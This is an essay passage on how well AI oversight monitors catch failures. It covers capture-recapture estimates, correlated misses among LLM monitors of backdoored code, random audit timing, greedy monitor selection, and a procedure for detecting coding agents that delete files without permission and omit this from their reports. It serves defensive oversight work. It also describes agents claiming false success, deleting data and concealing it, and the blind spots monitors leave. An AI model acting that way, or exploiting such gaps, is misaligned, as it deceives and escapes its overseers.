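Developers also have to choose a count that measures the detector's misses. Suppose reviewers confirm that 95 of 100 planted errors really are errors. *Four Ledgers, Not One Score* (2026) points out that this figure describes the planted errors and would be the same whether a detector found all of them or none. Reviewers can also add errors they notice themselves, but these measure a detector's misses only if the reviewers searched thoroughly enough.

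Planted failures test a monitor only on the kinds of failure that someone thought to plant. If those kinds make up 60% of real failures and the monitor catches 85% of them, its overall recall could be anywhere from 51% to 91%, depending on how many of the other 40% it catches. The developer usually doesn't know what share of real failures the planted kinds make up. A random audit can reveal an unknown kind of failure if the failure leaves a trace and the auditors recognise it. Mixing planted failures into the transcripts that auditors read would show how often the auditors recognise the known kinds.

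### Estimating the total from two monitors

Two monitors can provide evidence about failures that neither found. Suppose one finds 60 failures, another finds 50, and 30 are in both sets. The first monitor found 30 of the second one's 50, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all failures, there must be 100 in total. Ecologists call this method capture-recapture and use it to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. In general,

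N = n₁ × n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers found by each monitor and m is the number found by both. The two monitors found 80 different failures between them, so this estimate implies that both missed 20.

The calculation assumes that the monitors' detections are independent. If the monitors tend to find the same easy cases, m is too large and the estimate of the total is too low. For example, there might be 200 failures, 100 of which leave no trace that either monitor can read. The counts could still be 60, 50 and 30, and the formula would give 100.

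Mohl and colleagues ran two scanners with the same instructions, one using GPT-5.4 and the other Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their counts let readers compare the capture-recapture estimate with the number of flawed transcripts people confirmed in the same sample.

| Flaw | GPT-5.4 found | Sonnet 4.6 found | Both found | Estimated total | Confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer available to the model | 52 | 32 | 31 | 54 | 62 |
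| Ambiguous answer format | 14 | 12 | 10 | 17 | 20 |
| Answer easy to guess | 18 | 9 | 9 | 18 | 19 |
| Broken tool | 9 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 10 |

All four estimates are too low. In the first row, the formula implies that the two scanners together missed about one flawed transcript, but people found nine and may have missed others. The sample also included relatively few unflagged transcripts, and the weighted results suggest that the scanners together missed about a quarter of the flaws of this kind.

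Errors can also be negatively correlated. If one monitor specialises in sabotage and the other in cheating, they will have few detections in common and the estimate will be too high. If they have none in common, the formula gives no finite answer. A third monitor lets statisticians model some of the dependence between pairs, but it can't reveal failures that leave no trace that any of the three can detect.

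### How strongly AI monitors' errors correlate

*Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Jha, 2026) compared 24 open models as monitors of code that sometimes contained a backdoor. The monitors' suspicion scores for backdoored code had an average correlation of about 0.18 among weak monitors and 0.58 among competent monitors from different model families. Monitors from the same family agreed slightly more than those from different families (0.23 compared with 0.17), but the difference was not statistically significant.

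These correlations arise partly because competent monitors correctly find the same obvious backdoors, and partly because they make the same mistakes. Both effects increase the overlap between monitors, which makes a capture-recapture estimate too low.

If two monitors each miss 20% of failures and their misses have a correlation of 0.58, both would miss the same failure about 13% of the time, rather than the 4% calculated earlier. The 13% is only an illustration, because Jha measured correlations between scores, which can differ from correlations between misses.

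Studies outside monitoring measure shared mistakes more directly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. This happened more often when the models were individually accurate or shared a developer or base architecture. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

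Using different methods may provide more independent evidence than using models from different companies. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents that claim success when they have failed. Scores from a small trained classifier and a language model judge had a correlation of 0.41, and the two methods found partly different failures. When each could flag only 5% of runs, the classifier caught 51% of false successes and the judge caught 6%. Combining their scores, with three times as much weight on the classifier, gave an AUC of 0.855, a modest improvement.

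### Unpredictable timing

Random timing prevents polluters from adjusting to the schedule, as they did around air monitors whose measurement days were public. A monitor that runs each day with a probability of one in six costs the same on average as one that runs every sixth day, but if a factory pollutes on 17 days, the random monitor has about a 95% chance of measuring it on at least one of them.

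Deciding independently at random each day whether to monitor sometimes leaves long gaps. A regulator could avoid these by choosing one random day in each six-day block, which limits the gap to ten unmonitored days. But if the monitor runs on the second day of a block, anyone who notices knows it won't run on the next four days. Occasional extra measurements can reduce this problem.

A developer can record everything an AI agent does and choose which logs to review after the run, so the agent has no schedule to learn. Blocking monitors have to check actions as they happen, so a developer who can't check every action should use random numbers that the agent can't access to choose which ones to check.

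### Choosing a set of measurement points

A developer who can run only a few monitors needs a set that works well together. Andreas Krause and colleagues studied a similar problem in water networks, where engineers must choose which pipe junctions get contamination sensors. They simulated many contamination events and used a greedy method, which adds sensors one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improves detection.

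Suppose a developer has 100 known failures and can run two of three monitors. Monitor A catches 60 of the failures. B and C catch 50 each, with no overlap, and A's 60 are made up of 30 that B catches and 30 that C catches. The greedy method chooses A first, then either B or C, each of which would add 20 for a total of 80. Choosing B and C would have caught all 100.

The greedy method is not always optimal, but it has a guaranteed minimum. Let F(S) be the number of failures that a set of monitors S detects. If the developer can choose k monitors, the greedy set G and the best possible set S* satisfy

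F(G) ≥ (1 − 1/e) × F(S*)

so the greedy set detects at least 63% as many failures as the best one. The proof compares the two sets at each step. Adding all k monitors from the best set would close the gap between the current total and the best total, so at least one of them must close 1/k of it. The greedy method does at least as well with its next choice. After k choices, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the best total, which is never more than 1/e, or about 37%.

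The guarantee requires three conditions. An empty set of monitors detects nothing, adding a monitor never reduces detection, and a monitor adds no more to a larger set than to any smaller set contained in it. The third condition, called submodularity, holds when the developer counts failures that at least one monitor detects. The simple version of the guarantee also requires all monitors to cost the same.

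Real monitoring systems can break these conditions. An additional monitor can reduce detection if its false alarms overwhelm the reviewers. Some failures are visible only by comparing two sources, such as an agent's claim that it ran a test and a log with no record of the test. Neither source alone reveals the false claim, so the greedy method may never choose either. The guarantee also applies only to the failures in the developer's test set and the monitors on the list, and even the best possible set will miss a failure that none of those monitors can detect.

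### A monitoring procedure

These methods work best in a particular order. Suppose a developer is worried that coding agents delete data without permission and then hide it.

1. **Name the failure.** "Data loss" is too vague, because it includes deletions that the user requested. "The agent deletes a file that the user did not ask it to delete and leaves this out of its final report" is specific enough for two reviewers to agree on most cases.

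2. **Trace where it would show.** The storage log records the deletion, the user's instructions show whether the agent had permission, and the final report shows whether the agent disclosed it. The agent's reasoning may explain why it deleted the file, or may not mention it.

3. **Choose the measurement points.** Detecting this failure requires a comparison of the log, the instructions and the report. The developer should plant deletions of several kinds to check that the comparison works, including some through scripts that don't use an ordinary delete command.

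4. **Set the sampling rates.** If nobody can restore the files, the monitor has to check every deletion before it happens. If backups exist, a random sample of finished runs may be enough, with a higher rate for agents that have access to important data.

5. **Audit the negatives.** People read some unflagged runs chosen at random and others chosen by a risk score from a different measurement point. They should not see the monitor's verdict. Before they start, the developer decides what level of recall would be unacceptable and makes the audit large enough to detect it.

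6. **Report the interval.** The developer publishes the number of runs audited, the failures found and the range of recall that they allow. If the monitor had correctly flagged 200 hidden deletions and auditors found 10 more in a random 20,000 of 999,000 unflagged runs, the report would give a recall of 29%, with a 95% interval from 18% to 45%. It would also name the activity that the monitor didn't cover and any kinds of deletion that wouldn't appear in the storage log.
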